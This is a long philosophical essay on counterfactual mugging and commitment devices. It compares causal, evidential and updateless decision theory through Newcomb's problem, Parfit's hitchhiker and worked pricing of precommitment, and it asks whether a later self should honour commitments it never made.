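# Why heed your past self's commitments? The commitment-device argument and counterfactual mugging

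## Counterfactual mugging and the means of binding oneself

Counterfactual mugging is a thought experiment in decision theory. A predictor tosses a coin and the agent loses. The predictor then asks her for money, explaining that if she had won, it would have paid her a far larger sum, provided she is someone who pays when she loses. In this case, what the agent would have wanted to settle beforehand differs from what is best for her when she acts, although the two usually agree.

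Before the toss, she would gladly acquire a commitment device, meaning anything obtained in advance that makes her later self carry out a chosen act. Some people conclude that she should pay even if she never acquired one. That inference is much less clear than the case for acquiring the device.

### The case

Vladimir Nesov gave the problem its usual form in *Counterfactual Mugging* (2009), a post on the discussion forum LessWrong. Omega, a being the agent knows to be completely honest, tells her that it has tossed a fair coin. The coin fell tails, and Omega asks her for $100. Had it fallen heads, Omega would have given her $10,000, but only if she would have paid the $100 on tails. Omega can work out what she would do on tails even if the coin falls heads and it never asks her to pay. Some variants swap the two sides of the coin, but here tails is always the losing side.

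Call the agent before she knows how the coin fell the earlier self, and the same agent once she has learned that it fell tails the later self. Their positions differ as follows, with dollars standing for whatever the agent values:

- Before the toss, paying on tails is worth 0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950, and refusing is worth $0.
- After tails, paying is worth −$100, and refusing is worth $0.

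Both sums are correct. They differ only because the agent has learned that the coin landed tails, so heads has a weight of one half in the first sum and zero in the second. She has not become greedier or more impatient in between.

Nesov adds several conditions that rule out easy answers. Her payment changes nothing else in the world. She will never meet Omega again, so she cannot treat the $100 as an investment in her reputation. If they met repeatedly, even a theory that counts only the effects of an act would seem to favour paying, according to LessWrong's wiki entry on the case, because paying now improves her chances in the next round. Nesov also supposes that the coin falls the same way in nearly all the parallel worlds posited by the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, so almost no counterpart of hers collects the $10,000. And she hears of the game only after the coin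 has landed, so she could not arrange anything beforehand.

The two sums evaluate different things, an act and a policy. An act is what the agent does in her actual situation, such as handing over $100. A policy is a rule that assigns an act to every observation she might make. She has a decision to make only on tails, so her policy is either to pay when Omega asks or to refuse. Omega's reward on heads depends on her policy, while the loss on tails comes from the act of paying.

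A judgement is ex ante if it uses the probabilities held before the outcome is known, and ex post if it uses those held afterwards. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*, describe the ex ante perspective as what the agent would have wanted to commit to at some earlier time, which can be hypothetical. For Nesov's agent, the earlier time has to be hypothetical, because although she can calculate that the paying policy was worth $4,950, she was never aware of that prospect at a time when she could have acted on it.

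Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, present a card game that they regard as equivalent to counterfactual mugging. If they are right, the puzzle does not depend on Omega's strange habits. Alice draws a card that is either high or low, and may show it to Bob. Bob then states his probability p that the card is high, and Alice loses p² dollars. Bob's payoffs are set so that he does best by stating p honestly, and he is good at reasoning about Alice.

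Suppose Alice draws a low card. If she shows it, she loses nothing. But if she is someone who shows low cards, Bob will infer that a hidden card is high, and she will lose $1 whenever she draws a high one. If she always hides her card, Bob can do no better than p = 0.5, and she loses 25 cents every time. On average, showing low cards costs her 50 cents and hiding them costs 25. So Alice, holding a low card, must decide whether to give up 25 cents to reduce what she would have lost had she drawn a high one. Bob still has to predict her well, but nobody has set out to trick her.

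### What the later self should do, on three theories

Causal decision theory (CDT) is the view that an agent should choose the act whose effects have the highest expected value, given what she now knows. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2015) describes a common way to make this precise. One draws a graph of causes and effects, removes the links between the agent's act and its usual causes, sets the act to each option in turn, and works out what changes as a result.

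According to evidential decision theory (EDT), she should choose the act that would be the best news, again given what she now knows. For each act, she supposes that she performs it, revises her expectations as she would on learning that she had, and compares the results.

In *Functional Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) use the smoking lesion problem to separate CDT from EDT. In an imaginary world, smoking is harmless, but a lesion causes people both to love smoking and to develop cancer. Someone who follows CDT smokes, since smoking cannot give her the lesion. Someone who follows EDT, on the standard reading, refrains because finding herself smoking would be bad news about her health. In *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, Sjölander (2026) finds no consensus on which theory is right after decades of debate.

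The dispute between CDT and EDT makes no difference to the mugging, because the later self refuses under both. Under CDT, she refuses because paying causes her to lose $100 and has no other effect. Under EDT, she refuses because she already knows that the coin fell tails. Although Omega's conduct is closely correlated with hers, paying is now evidence only that she will be $100 poorer, not that she will receive $10,000. Both theories are updateful in their standard forms, meaning that they evaluate acts by the agent's current probabilities, and her current probability of heads is zero.

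Updateless decision theory (UDT), which Wei Dai proposed in 2009, drops that feature. An agent who follows it adopts the policy that is best by a prior, a set of probabilities that she does not revise as she observes more. Dai's theory has an exact formula, but Demski and Garrabrant describe the idea in words as doing whatever your earlier self would have committed to do. Under the prior, heads and tails are equally likely and the paying policy is worth $4,950, so the later self pays.

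*Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (2023) treats updatelessness as separate from any account of what depends on the agent's choice. An agent can evaluate a rule causally or evidentially, and in either case it can condition on its current observation or decline to. Counterfactual mugging tests whether the agent conditions on that observation, so CDT and EDT, which both do, give the same answer.

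### Newcomb's problem, its transparent version and the hitchhiker

Several older puzzles also involve a predictor who rewards people for what they are going to do, but an argument that works for one puzzle does not necessarily apply to the mugging.

*Newcomb's Problem and Two Principles of Choice* (Nozick 1969) introduced philosophers to Newcomb's problem, the best-known case of this kind. In Yudkowsky and Soares's version, an agent faces a transparent box A containing $1,000 and an opaque box B containing either $1,000,000 or nothing. She may take both boxes or only B. A predictor who is right 99% of the time has already put the million in B if and only if she predicted that the agent would take only B.

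Under EDT, taking only B is worth 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000, while taking both is worth $1,000 plus a 1% chance of the million, or $11,000. An agent who follows CDT reasons that B is already full or already empty and that A adds $1,000 either way, so she takes both. Unlike the later self in the mugging, who knows how the coin landed, she chooses without knowing whether B is full.

In another version of the problem, both boxes are transparent, and the predictor fills B if and only if she expects the agent to take only B on seeing both boxes full. Suppose the agent sees that both are full. Under CDT she still takes both, and now under EDT she does too, because she can see the million and her choice is no longer evidence about whether it is there. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz defends taking both in *On Functional Decision Theory* because it guarantees her $1,000 more, even though almost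 everyone who takes one box leaves with a million and most who take both leave with $1,000.

In *Binding and pre-emptive binding in Newcomb's Problem*, Schwarz reports that few of the one-boxers in his undergraduate class reasoned as EDT requires. They argued instead, without appealing to counterfactual mugging, that committing oneself to one box makes it likely that the predictor supplies the million. After some discussion, many agreed that this also supports taking one box in the transparent version.

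Parfit's hitchhiker, named after the philosopher Derek Parfit, has the same structure with higher stakes. A traveller is dying in the desert. A driver who is very good at reading people will take her to town only if he predicts that she will pay him on arrival. Once she is safe in town, paying no longer benefits her. *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* (2020) treats this as the same game as the transparent Newcomb problem, since in both the agent sees what the predictor has done before she chooses.

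| Case | What the agent knows when she acts | CDT | EDT | UDT | Who gains from the policy UDT favours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomb's problem | Not whether box B is full | Take both | Take only B | Take only B | The agent who acts |
| Transparent boxes | That B is full | Take both | Take both | Take only B | The agent who acts |
| Parfit's hitchhiker | That she is safe in town | Refuse | Refuse | Pay | The agent who acts |
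| Counterfactual mugging | That the coin fell tails | Refuse | Refuse | Pay | The agent as she would have been on heads |

The mugging differs from every other case in the last column. The hitchhiker in town can say that she is alive because she is someone who pays, since a traveller who would have refused is still in the desert. The later self in the mugging cannot say anything similar. Omega asks for the $100 on tails whatever sort of person she is, so someone who refuses is in the same position but $100 richer. All the benefit of paying is in the heads branch, which did not happen.

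Abram Demski makes this distinction in *Two Types of Updatelessness*. In what he calls all-upside cases, an agent who reasons from her earlier self's standpoint does better in the situation she is actually in. In mixed-upside cases, the gains go to other possible selves that the deciding self no longer believes in, and the claim that the policy has a higher expected value depends entirely on the prior. LessWrong's entry places the mugging in the mixed-upside class, and places Newcomb's problem and the hitchhiker outside it.

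The label "all-upside" is a little too generous to the hitchhiker case, because once she reaches town, paying only costs her money, as it does in the mugging. A comment under Demski's post draws the contrast in a way that avoids this difficulty. In an all-upside case, if the agent chose differently, her present situation would never have arisen, whereas in the mugging she exists whatever she does. This works best with a predictor who never errs, since a fallible driver will sometimes rescue a traveller who then keeps her money. Even so, most travellers who would refuse to pay die in the desert, while no one who refuses Omega on tails is worse off for it. An argument for paying Omega therefore can't rely on the hitchhiker's best reason for paying.

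### Ways of binding oneself

The idea of binding oneself is far older than counterfactual mugging. Ulysses had his crew tie him to the mast so that he could hear the Sirens without steering towards them. In the mid-1950s Robert Strotz modelled people who restrict their future choices because they expect their preferences to change, while Thomas Schelling showed how a negotiator can gain by visibly giving up options. The mugging is closer to Schelling's bargaining than to Ulysses, since the agent's preferences never change and the commitment device benefits her through what someone else expects her to do.

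Commitment devices differ in how much they leave for the later self to decide:

The earlier self can bind the later self by physical force. It gives an agent $100 that it cannot get back, with instructions to give the money to Omega if the coin lands tails. This is binding in the strict sense because the later self has no choice left to make.

An agent can bind herself by setting a penalty for refusing to pay. In Nesov's own example, she signs a contract with a third party under which she loses $1,000 if Omega asks for the $100 and she refuses. Her later self still chooses, but between losing $100 and losing $1,000, so she pays even under CDT, as she would with any penalty above $100.

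She might **change her goals or dispositions**, for example by taking a pill that makes her care about honouring bets she would have accepted, or by training herself until she would no longer seriously consider refusing. Another comment under Demski's post describes an agent who can modify herself today into one that pays tomorrow, and points out that ordinary expected-utility reasoning already favours the modification. The later self then pays willingly, though her willingness comes from the change.

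**A bare resolution.** She decides beforehand that she will pay, and does nothing else.

It is doubtful whether a bare resolution belongs on the list. Omega rewards her on heads only if it predicts that she would pay on tails, so a vow she would break earns her nothing. If resolving to pay changes her enough that she would do so, it is an easy way of changing her disposition. If it leaves her as free as before, she will still have to choose whether to hand over the $100, and to ask why her earlier decision should count. Some theorists of planning defend keeping to the resolution, which they call resolute choice.

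Talk of commitment in the mugging can therefore concern any of three questions, and agreement on one is easily mistaken for agreement on another.

1. Should the earlier self buy a device, if she has the chance? LessWrong's entry reports general agreement that an agent who can precommit should do so.
2. Should the later self pay if she resolved to do so before the toss but acquired no device? Nothing now forces her or penalises her, and the resolution is the only thing that separates her from someone who never thought about the matter.
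3. Should she pay if she never resolved anything? This is the position of Nesov's agent, who first hears of the game when she has already lost it. The only commitment she can appeal to is a hypothetical one, which she never made but would have made had she considered the case in advance.

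## When the earlier self should buy a commitment device, and at what price

Nesov's agent hears of the game too late to prepare for it. To put a price on a commitment device, suppose instead that Omega announces the game the day before the toss. A shopkeeper offers the agent a device that will make her hand over $100 if the coin falls tails. It costs a nonrefundable c dollars, due up front. She follows CDT or EDT, so she expects her later self to refuse to hand over the $100 unless something makes her do it.

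### The highest price

If she buys the device and Omega predicts perfectly, she gains $10,000 − c on heads and loses $100 + c on tails. Her expected gain is

0.5 × (10,000 − c) − 0.5 × (100 + c) = 4,950 − c.

If she does not buy the device, Omega foresees that she will refuse to pay, and she gains and loses nothing whichever way the coin lands. She should therefore buy the device at any price below $4,950.

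That figure applies only if she expects to refuse. The device's value to the earlier self comes from changing what her later self does. Someone who follows UDT would pay Omega without the device, so she should pay nothing for it.

The price also depends on the terms of sale. If the shopkeeper charges only when the coin falls tails, the buyer can agree to a fee of up to $9,900, because she will owe it only half the time. The device should also enforce the fee, since her later self would prefer not to pay it. A penalty contract like Nesov's can cost much less, because she will not refuse Omega and so will never pay the $1,000 penalty. A commenter under another LessWrong post, *Precommitting to paying Omega* (topynate, 2009), mentions putting $101 in escrow, which is a dollar more than she could save by refusing.

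The price depends on the game. In the transparent version of Newcomb's problem, with a predictor who is right 99% of the time, *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* gives the expected winnings of a CDT or EDT agent as $11,000 without a binding commitment and $990,010 with one, so she should pay up to the difference, $979,010. In counterfactual mugging, if Omega offered only $101 on heads and still asked for $100 on tails, the device would be worth at most 50 cents.

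All these sums treat every dollar as equally valuable. For most people, losing $5,000 hurts more than gaining $5,000 helps, and the device replaces a certain $0 with a gamble, so aversion to risk lowers its price. Economists often model a risk-averse person as someone who values wealth by its logarithm. If such a person owns W dollars, the highest price she will pay is the c that solves

(W + 10,000 − c) × (W − 100 − c) = W².

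She would pay about $4,823 for the device if she had $100,000, about $3,747 if she had $10,000, and only about $802 if she had $1,000. At the original stakes, she would accept a free device as long as she had slightly more than $101. At stakes of $101 and $100, she would turn down a free device unless she had more than $10,100.

### When Omega can be wrong

Now let Omega make mistakes. Write a for the probability that it predicts payment if she buys the device, and b for the probability that it predicts payment if she does not. Buying raises her expected winnings on the heads side by 5,000(a − b) and costs her an expected $50 on the tails side, so the highest price is

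5,000(a − b) − 50.

If Omega is right with probability p about both buyers and non-buyers, then a = p and b = 1 − p, and the price becomes 5,000(2p − 1) − 50, which is positive when p is greater than 0.505. The device is worth $4,850 if Omega is right 99% of the time, $2,450 at 75%, and $50 at 51%.

The threshold is so low because the prize is a hundred times the payment. For a prize G and a payment L, accuracy must exceed ½ + L/(2G). The commenter who mentions the escrow account also says that a predictor with 50.1% accuracy can be good enough if the payoffs are right. Under this formula, that requires a prize more than 500 times the payment, or over $50,000 for the usual $100. If the prize were $101 and the payment $100, Omega would have to be right more than 99.5% of the time.

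The commenter adds that the agent must be unable to fool the predictor. The commenter could perhaps play Omega with 90% success by reading what people write online about Newcomb's problem. But an agent who bought a device and told nobody would look exactly like one who had bought nothing, so a and b would be equal and the device would lose her $50 on average. The device is also useless against a predictor who guesses "refuse" about everyone, even if that predictor is almost always right because almost everyone refuses. A high rate of correct predictions is therefore not enough. Omega must be more likely to predict payment from buyers than from non-buyers, by at least one percentage point at the original stakes.

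### Timing

So far, Omega has examined the agent after she bought the device. The table shows what happens under other arrangements, still assuming a perfect predictor.

| When the shopkeeper makes his offer | An agent who follows CDT | An agent who follows EDT |
|---|---|---|
| (a) She does not know how the coin falls, and Omega has yet to examine her | Buys below $4,950 | Buys below $4,950 |
| (b) She does not know how the coin falls, but Omega will rely on an old scan of her | Declines, even if the device is free | Buys below $4,950 if buying shows that Omega predicted payment; declines if buying is no evidence of this |
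| (c) She knows that the coin fell tails | Declines | Declines |

In case (a), it doesn't matter whether the coin has already landed. If it landed an hour ago and nobody has told her the result, her probability of heads is still one half, and buying the device still causes Omega to predict that she will pay. But if she glimpses the coin and now gives heads a probability of h, the device is worth 10,000h − 100(1 − h), which is positive as long as h is above about 0.0099. Even if she is 99% sure that the coin landed tails, she should pay up to a dollar for the device.

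In case (b), suppose Omega scanned her last year, and let r be her probability that the scan led it to predict payment. Under CDT, buying the device cannot change r. She expects 5,000r − 50 − c if she buys and 5,000r if she does not, so buying is worse by $50 + c whatever r is. She would pay up to $50 to stop someone from fitting her with a free device.

The answer can differ under EDT, which counts what the purchase is evidence of as well as what it causes. If Omega could tell from last year's scan that she would one day buy the device, then buyers are people Omega expected to pay, and the price is again $4,950. But if she already knows what Omega concluded from the scan, or knows herself so well that she learns nothing new from the purchase, then buying is not evidence of anything useful, and she declines, as she would under CDT.

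Nesov's agent is in case (c). Once she knows the coin fell tails, buying the device costs her $100 + c and gains her nothing on either theory.

Timing also matters to a well-known defence of standard decision theory, which Meacham (2009) examines and rejects in *Binding and Its Consequences*. Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne describe cases in which rational agents do badly because they cannot bind themselves. In one, Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many smaller and smaller pieces and offers them to Eve one by one. The whole apple is worth 1 unit of value to her, but if she takes infinitely many pieces, she is expelled from Eden and loses 10 units. Each piece is worth taking whatever she does about the others, so she takes them all and ends up with −9. If she could bind herself to stop after some large finite number, she would stay in Eden with nearly the whole apple, so this ability is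 worth almost 10 units to her. The three philosophers conclude that Eve does badly because she lacks this ability, and that her loss does not count against the theory she follows.

Meacham points out that the same excuse doesn't work for CDT in Newcomb's problem. If the predictor made her prediction before the agent was born, a CDT agent with every power to bind herself will still take both boxes and leave with $1,000, since nothing she does affects the prediction. An EDT agent does badly with transparent boxes, but she can avoid this by binding herself before she looks inside. So an EDT agent has to bind herself before she learns too much, while a CDT agent also has to do it before the predictor gathers evidence.

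### What a CDT agent would turn herself into

An agent who could rewrite how she makes decisions would not need a separate commitment device for every game. Soares and Fallenstein ask which decision rule a CDT agent would adopt if she could choose any.

They begin with a program that follows CDT and will soon play a prisoner's dilemma against an exact copy of itself. Each scores 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. Before the copying, CDT recommends that the program rewrite itself to cooperate, because the copy will inherit the change. Afterwards, CDT recommends leaving its code unchanged, because changing one program no longer changes the other. The program's preferences are the same at both times, and only what it can cause has changed.

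In general, they argue, an agent following CDT at time t should change into one that always does whatever would have had the best causal effects from t onwards. Such an agent does well in every Newcomblike problem that begins after t and badly in those that began earlier. *Son of CDT*, an entry on the explanatory website Arbital, gives this agent its usual name and describes how it behaves. Son-of-CDT takes one box if Omega examines it before setting up Newcomb's problem, but takes both if Omega predicted its choice by examining the original CDT agent.

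Suppose an agent rewrites herself in this way on 1 March, before she knows anything about the coin. She will pay on tails if Omega examines her on 2 March, but refuse if Omega relies on a scan from February. She chose not to honour predictions from February because doing so would have cost her an expected $50 and, according to CDT, gained her nothing.

Soares and Fallenstein show how an opponent could exploit this exception in a case they call Retro Blackmail. A researcher has a copy of a wealthy AI system's original source code, and can release a virus that will cost the researcher and the system $150 million each unless the system pays $100 million. The researcher is cautious and will release the virus only if confident that the system will pay. The system can rewrite itself after the researcher obtains the code but before the researcher decides whether to release the virus.

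A system that would use this chance to rule out paying would be safe from the blackmail, because the researcher could predict this from the original code. But under CDT, the system cannot influence the researcher's reading of that code, so ruling out payment can only turn a loss of $100 million into a loss of $150 million. On one way of drawing the causal graph, the system would pay $49 million to avoid being made immune to the blackmail, much as the agent with the old scan would pay up to $50 to avoid a free device.

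This limits the argument that the later self should pay because she would have bought a commitment device before the toss. If she follows CDT, she would have bought one only if she could have done so before Omega gathered its evidence about her. Nesov stipulates that Omega can work out what she would do, but doesn't say when it gathered that evidence. If it relied on a scan from her infancy, she would never have had a reason under CDT to buy a device. Arguing that she should pay even then requires a further premise, such as that she should choose as if her decision settled what Omega had already predicted.

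### A market in escapes

The device is worth $4,950 only if the later self cannot get rid of it. If the coin lands tails, the device will cost her $100, so she would pay anyone up to $100 to disable it. Suppose a locksmith offers to do this for $40. She accepts, and is $60 better off than if she had paid Omega. But Omega can foresee this, so it gives her nothing on heads. A device with a $40 escape is therefore worse than no device, since she pays its price c plus an average of $20 and gets nothing in return.

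The device must therefore be irrevocable, at least in the sense that escaping from it costs more than $100. Nesov's contract sets a penalty of $1,000, but she could escape it for less by buying a release from the third party. He receives the penalty only if she refuses Omega, which she won't do while the contract is in force. Once the coin has fallen tails, they would therefore both gain if he released her for $50. If Omega expects them to make this deal, the contract is worthless to the earlier self, who needs a third party who will not sell a release. Ulysses faced the same difficulty with his crew, and told them in advance to tie him tighter if he begged them to let him go.

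The difficulty is greater for an agent who tries to bind herself by changing her own character, because she can also undo the change. In the discussion under *Precommitting to paying Omega*, topynate allows that one might wire a device to the brain that takes over when Omega appears, but thinks it is harder to design a mind that does not want to undo the change on learning that the coin fell tails. The commenter with the escrow account suggests relying on something the agent already values. If breaking her word would trouble her more than losing $100, she will pay. Her conscience then works like a penalty clause with a limited penalty. The commenter expects it to be enough to make her pay $100, but not to make her commit murder if Omega asked.

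The commenter also compares the mugging to nuclear deterrence. Retaliating after an attack saves nobody, just as paying on tails gains nothing, but an enemy who expects retaliation may never attack. The commenter argues that a government that cannot rely on bluffing will end up choosing officers who really would fire, testing them with drills they believe are real, and dismissing those who hold back. In reply, topynate notes that such systems also make retaliation immediate and automatic. This removes the time in which someone might look for a way out, as the later self in the mugging would by looking for her locksmith.

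### Binding oneself against unspecified cases

The shopkeeper's customer knows which game she is about to play. Someone who doesn't expect any particular game might still consider committing herself to pay Omega, in case they ever meet. If she puts the chance of such a game at one in a million, the device is worth about half a cent to her, so she should buy it only if it is almost free. She must also consider which agents other than Omega she might meet.

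Schwarz accepts, at least for the sake of argument, that an agent who knows she will face Newcomb's problem should bind herself to taking one box before the predictor acts. The philosopher Wolfgang Spohn goes further and holds that people should bind themselves even if they do not know whether they will ever face the problem. Schwarz objects with a case he calls Newcomb's Revenge. The agent faces the same choice of boxes, but a demon has tried to find out what she would do in the original problem. The demon puts a million dollars in the opaque box if she would take both boxes there, and leaves it empty if she would take only one.

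A reader asked Schwarz whether an agent could bind herself to take one box in the original problem and both boxes in the Revenge. He answered that everyone takes both in the Revenge anyway. Agents disposed to take one box in the original problem leave with $1,000, and the rest leave with $1,001,000. The demon penalises the first group for what they would do in the original problem, so no choice they make in the Revenge can avoid the penalty.

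With perfect predictors, a disposition to take one box gains her $999,000 in Newcomb's problem and loses her $1,000,000 in Newcomb's Revenge. The disposition is worth having only if she is at least slightly more likely to face the original problem than the Revenge. Schwarz finds neither case more far-fetched and concludes that nobody can say which disposition is better without more information about the world.

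In the comments under *Counterfactual Mugging*, a reader invents a similar case involving No-mega, who asks for nothing and gives $10,000 to anyone who would have refused Omega. Being someone who pays is worth $4,950 on average if the agent meets Omega and costs $10,000 if she meets No-mega. Even if the disposition to pay were free, it would be worth acquiring only if Omega were at least about twice as likely to appear as No-mega.

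One of Schwarz's readers replies that trustworthiness is rewarded more often than it is punished, since people constantly judge one another's character and place more trust in those who won't abuse it, while demons who punish trustworthiness are rare. This seems right, though incomplete. Lenders and employers have a reason to seek out people who keep their word because they gain by dealing with them, and it is hard to think of anyone with a comparable reason to reward the unreliable. A second reader suspects that these examples look like Newcomb's problem only if people care about nothing except money or pleasure. Real people also care about their integrity, their reputation and those they deal with, and anyone who does has an ordinary reason to be trustworthy.

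The reply also works better for Parfit's hitchhiker than for the mugging, because someone whom others trust gets the benefits herself. To support a disposition to pay Omega, we would need everyday cases where people do better by being willing to pay after they lose. A comment under Nesov's post gives a possible example. A company is selling the last two of a hundred lottery tickets, at $100 each, for a prize of $10,000. You are away, so your friend Bob buys one for you with his own money. It loses, and he asks you for $100.

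One reader thinks you owe Bob the repayment. Others reply that you have a long friendship with him to protect and want him to do the same for you next time. Another doubts that Bob would have withheld the winnings if he had expected you not to repay him. Friendship and the prospect of future favors are ordinary reasons to repay Bob, but Nesov's conditions rule out both with Omega.

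## From buying the device to paying without it

Under Nesov's conditions, the later self has no friend to repay and no further game to prepare for. She can still work out that her earlier self would have spent thousands of dollars on a device to make her pay, had she known about the game in time. Some people think this shows that she should pay. If the payment was worth so much to her before the toss, it seems strange to refuse now, when paying costs only $100 and requires no device.

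### The argument

The reasoning has four premises and a conclusion.

1. Before the toss, paying on tails is the best policy.
2. An earlier self who expects to refuse would therefore pay for a device that makes her later self pay.
3. The device is worth having only for the payment it secures. An agent who would pay anyway wastes whatever she spends on it.
4. If it is rational to pay to be forced to do something, it is rational to do it unforced.
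5. So the later self should pay, even though nothing forces her.

Premise 4 is the bridge premise, since it leads from a claim about the earlier self to a claim about the later one.

Premise 1 is the calculation that gives the paying policy a value of $4,950. Premise 2 follows under CDT only if Omega has not yet examined the agent, because of the exception for old scans. The words "who expects to refuse" are also necessary, because without them Premise 2 would be false of everyone who accepts the conclusion and acts on it.

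The conclusion follows from premises 2 and 4 alone. Premise 3 is meant to make premise 4 believable. If the device only brings about a payment, and that makes it worth thousands of dollars, then an agent who can make the same payment without the device seems to have every reason to pay.

### Three agents compared

Three agents hear about the game the day before the toss. Ruth resolves to pay on tails, and she keeps her resolutions. Bea doubts she would keep hers, so she buys the device for c dollars. Nora does neither and will refuse to pay if Omega asks. Omega predicts all three perfectly.

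| Agent | Heads | Tails | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth keeps her resolution | $10,000 | −$100 | $4,950 |
| Bea buys the device | $10,000 − c | −$100 − c | $4,950 − c |
| Nora does neither | $0 | $0 | $0 |

Ruth finishes c dollars ahead of Bea whichever way the coin falls. Premise 3 is therefore right about Bea, who would have saved the price of the device if she had been more like Ruth.

Ruth does better than Nora only on average. She is $10,000 better off if the coin lands heads and $100 worse off if it lands tails.

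Suppose the device costs $1,000 and the coin falls tails. Bea has lost $1,100, and Ruth is about to lose $100. Ruth did well not to buy the device, but she keeps the $1,000 she saved whether or not she pays Omega. If she refuses, she ends the day with as much as Nora. If the coin had fallen heads, a perfect Omega would have foreseen her refusal and given her nothing, but it fell tails.

The saving is a good reason to be like Ruth rather than Bea. An earlier self who could train herself, for less than c dollars, to keep her resolutions should do that instead of buying the device, unless the training would also make her keep foolish ones. But the saving does not by itself give the later self a reason to hand over $100.

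A commitment device is like a bicycle lock. A cyclist buys a lock because some people steal bicycles. He could save the money in a town without thieves, so he has a good reason to want honest neighbours, but this doesn't show that a thief would gain by leaving the bicycle alone. In counterfactual mugging, the cyclist and the thief are the same person on different days, but it doesn't follow that what the earlier self saves must matter to the later one.

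### What it costs to bind oneself

McClennen (1993) gives a general form of the argument from cost in *Rationality, Constitutions, and the Ethics of Rules*. An agent makes two choices in sequence. At the outset she likes one plan best, but she foresees that she will want to abandon it at the second choice. If she reasons as standard theory requires, she treats the second choice as though nothing had come before it, so she cannot expect to carry out the plan she likes best.

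She can get round this by paying someone a fee to carry out irrevocable written instructions at the second choice. McClennen regards this as second best, because she gets what she wanted minus the fee. He finds the same waste on a larger scale in societies whose members follow rules only under threat. Enforcement uses up resources, its surveillance destroys privacy, its penalties take away freedom, and people still comply only in part. He concludes that the standard theory of rational choice has unacceptable consequences by its own standard. Agents who could simply accept a rule or a plan as binding would avoid these losses.

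The comparison between Ruth and Bea is stronger than the table suggests when the device is on sale. If Nora knows about the game, knows that she will refuse, and can buy the device for less than $4,950, she ought to buy it even by the standards of CDT, which puts her in Bea's position. So among agents who plan sensibly and can buy the device, those who cannot rely on their own resolutions lose $100 + c on tails, while Ruth loses only $100, and she does better than they do on heads too.

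But Nesov's agent never had a chance to buy a device. If she is the kind of person who refuses to pay, she has spent nothing on a device and loses nothing on tails. Ruth's advantage on both sides of the coin therefore disappears in the case people disagree about most.

McClennen's cases also differ from the mugging in what the later self knows. His agents change their minds without learning anything relevant, which is why he can describe them as divided against themselves. In the mugging, the later self has learned how the coin fell. Verbeek notes in *Justifying Rational Choice* that we can plausibly require an acceptable plan to stay acceptable throughout only if no unforeseen information arrives. With new information, the agent may find that she would never have adopted the plan had she known it earlier.

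Both sides can use this. Ruth would never have planned to pay if she had known that the coin would land tails. But she knew there was an even chance of tails, which would leave her in front of Omega with nothing to gain, and she resolved to pay in that case.

Andreou, in *Commitment and Resoluteness in Rational Choice*, writes that paying to penalise or remove one's other options may be "a needlessly roundabout route" to the benefits of self-control. This holds, she adds, if a rational agent can stick to a plan that conflicts with her present preferences, in which case only people who are irrationally irresolute need devices. Andreou looks for separate arguments that such an agent is possible, for example that it can be rational not to reopen a question one has settled. This suggests that the cost of devices cannot establish on its own that rational resoluteness is possible, since it shows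 only that such resoluteness would be valuable.

Devices can also be hard to get. Andreou describes persistent procrastinators who sincerely want to stop but put off finding a device that would help them. Someone who can rely on her own resolutions doesn't need to find one, which is an advantage besides the saving.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith uses the commitment-device argument in his discussion of Parfit's hitchhiker. He says that in the desert he would gladly rig a bomb to blow off his arm in the city if he didn't pay the driver. With the bomb in place, paying would be the obvious choice. But then he wonders why he should bother with the trouble and expense of a bomb when he could just pay. He might not have a bomb or know how to make one, and he would rather his survival not depend on that. He suggests learning to make and keep commitments, a skill that can be used anywhere, and credits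 Carl Shulman with this view.

This is hard to fault as advice to someone who has not yet entered the desert. But like the saving in the table, it is a reason to acquire an ability beforehand. Someone who already has the ability can still ask, once she is safe in the city, whether to use it. The hitchhiker can answer that she is alive because she is someone who pays, but the later self in the mugging needs a different reason to pay.

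### Choosing a way of deciding in advance

In a reply to Chris Leong, who writes about decision theory on LessWrong, Demski defends paying without relying on what devices cost. Leong leans towards paying but finds it harder to justify than most people expect. The later self made no commitment and did not know about the game, so Leong thinks anyone who wants her to act as if she had committed must explain why. In Newcomb's problem, someone who acts as if she had committed to one box finds that, in effect, she had, and collects the million. But when the coin lands tails in the mugging, someone who acts as if she had made no commitment turns out to be right and keeps $100.

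Demski replies that thinking about how to make decisions is partly planning how one will make them later. When he thinks about the mugging in advance, he wants to be someone who pays, and he counts this in favour of any theory that recommends paying. More generally, he counts it against a decision theory if someone using it would want to bind herself in advance to one act but would choose a different one when the time came. CDT and EDT both fail this test in the mugging, while UDT passes.

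He allows that new information can change what a person should do. He might set out for the grocery store and turn back when he learns it is closed. But he never thought he should go even if it was closed. A CDT agent who expects to meet Omega is in a stranger position, because she thinks beforehand that it would be best to pay if the coin fell tails, and then thinks it best to refuse when it does. All she has learned is that the coin fell tails, which her earlier opinion already took into account.

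In *Notes on "Can you control the past"*, comments written for Carlsmith, Soares applies a similar test to a theory that recommends taking one box in the ordinary Newcomb problem but both boxes when they are transparent. Agents who follow this theory expect to die in the desert if they become Parfit's hitchhiker. They would pay in advance to turn themselves into agents who pay the driver, as long as he makes his prediction after the change. Soares therefore calls the theory reflectively inconsistent, meaning that its followers would choose to abandon it.

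Whether a theory passes this test depends on which expectations the agent uses to judge it. If an EDT agent asks which decision procedure will give her the most in each future situation, judged by what she will know then, the answer is EDT, because EDT already applies that standard. Demski calls this circular and says that the same reasoning could vindicate any procedure. He thinks the agent should use the expectations she has now, while she is choosing between procedures. He claims that CDT and EDT agents who do this will both choose UDT. But as Son-of-CDT shows, a CDT agent will do so only for predictions that Omega has not yet made.

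Demski's own standard is open to a similar complaint. UDT also judges by earlier expectations, so naturally it does well when an agent judges every theory by them. His defence is that an agent who is choosing how to decide in future has no other expectations to use. She can't use what she will believe after the toss, because the toss hasn't happened yet.

This defence suits people who think about the mugging before they meet Omega. Nesov's agent only starts thinking about it after she has lost the coin toss. If she now chooses a policy for the rest of her life based on what she currently expects, she should prefer "pay in every mugging except this one" to "pay in every mugging". The exception saves her $100 and has no downside, as long as no future Omega penalizes her for it.

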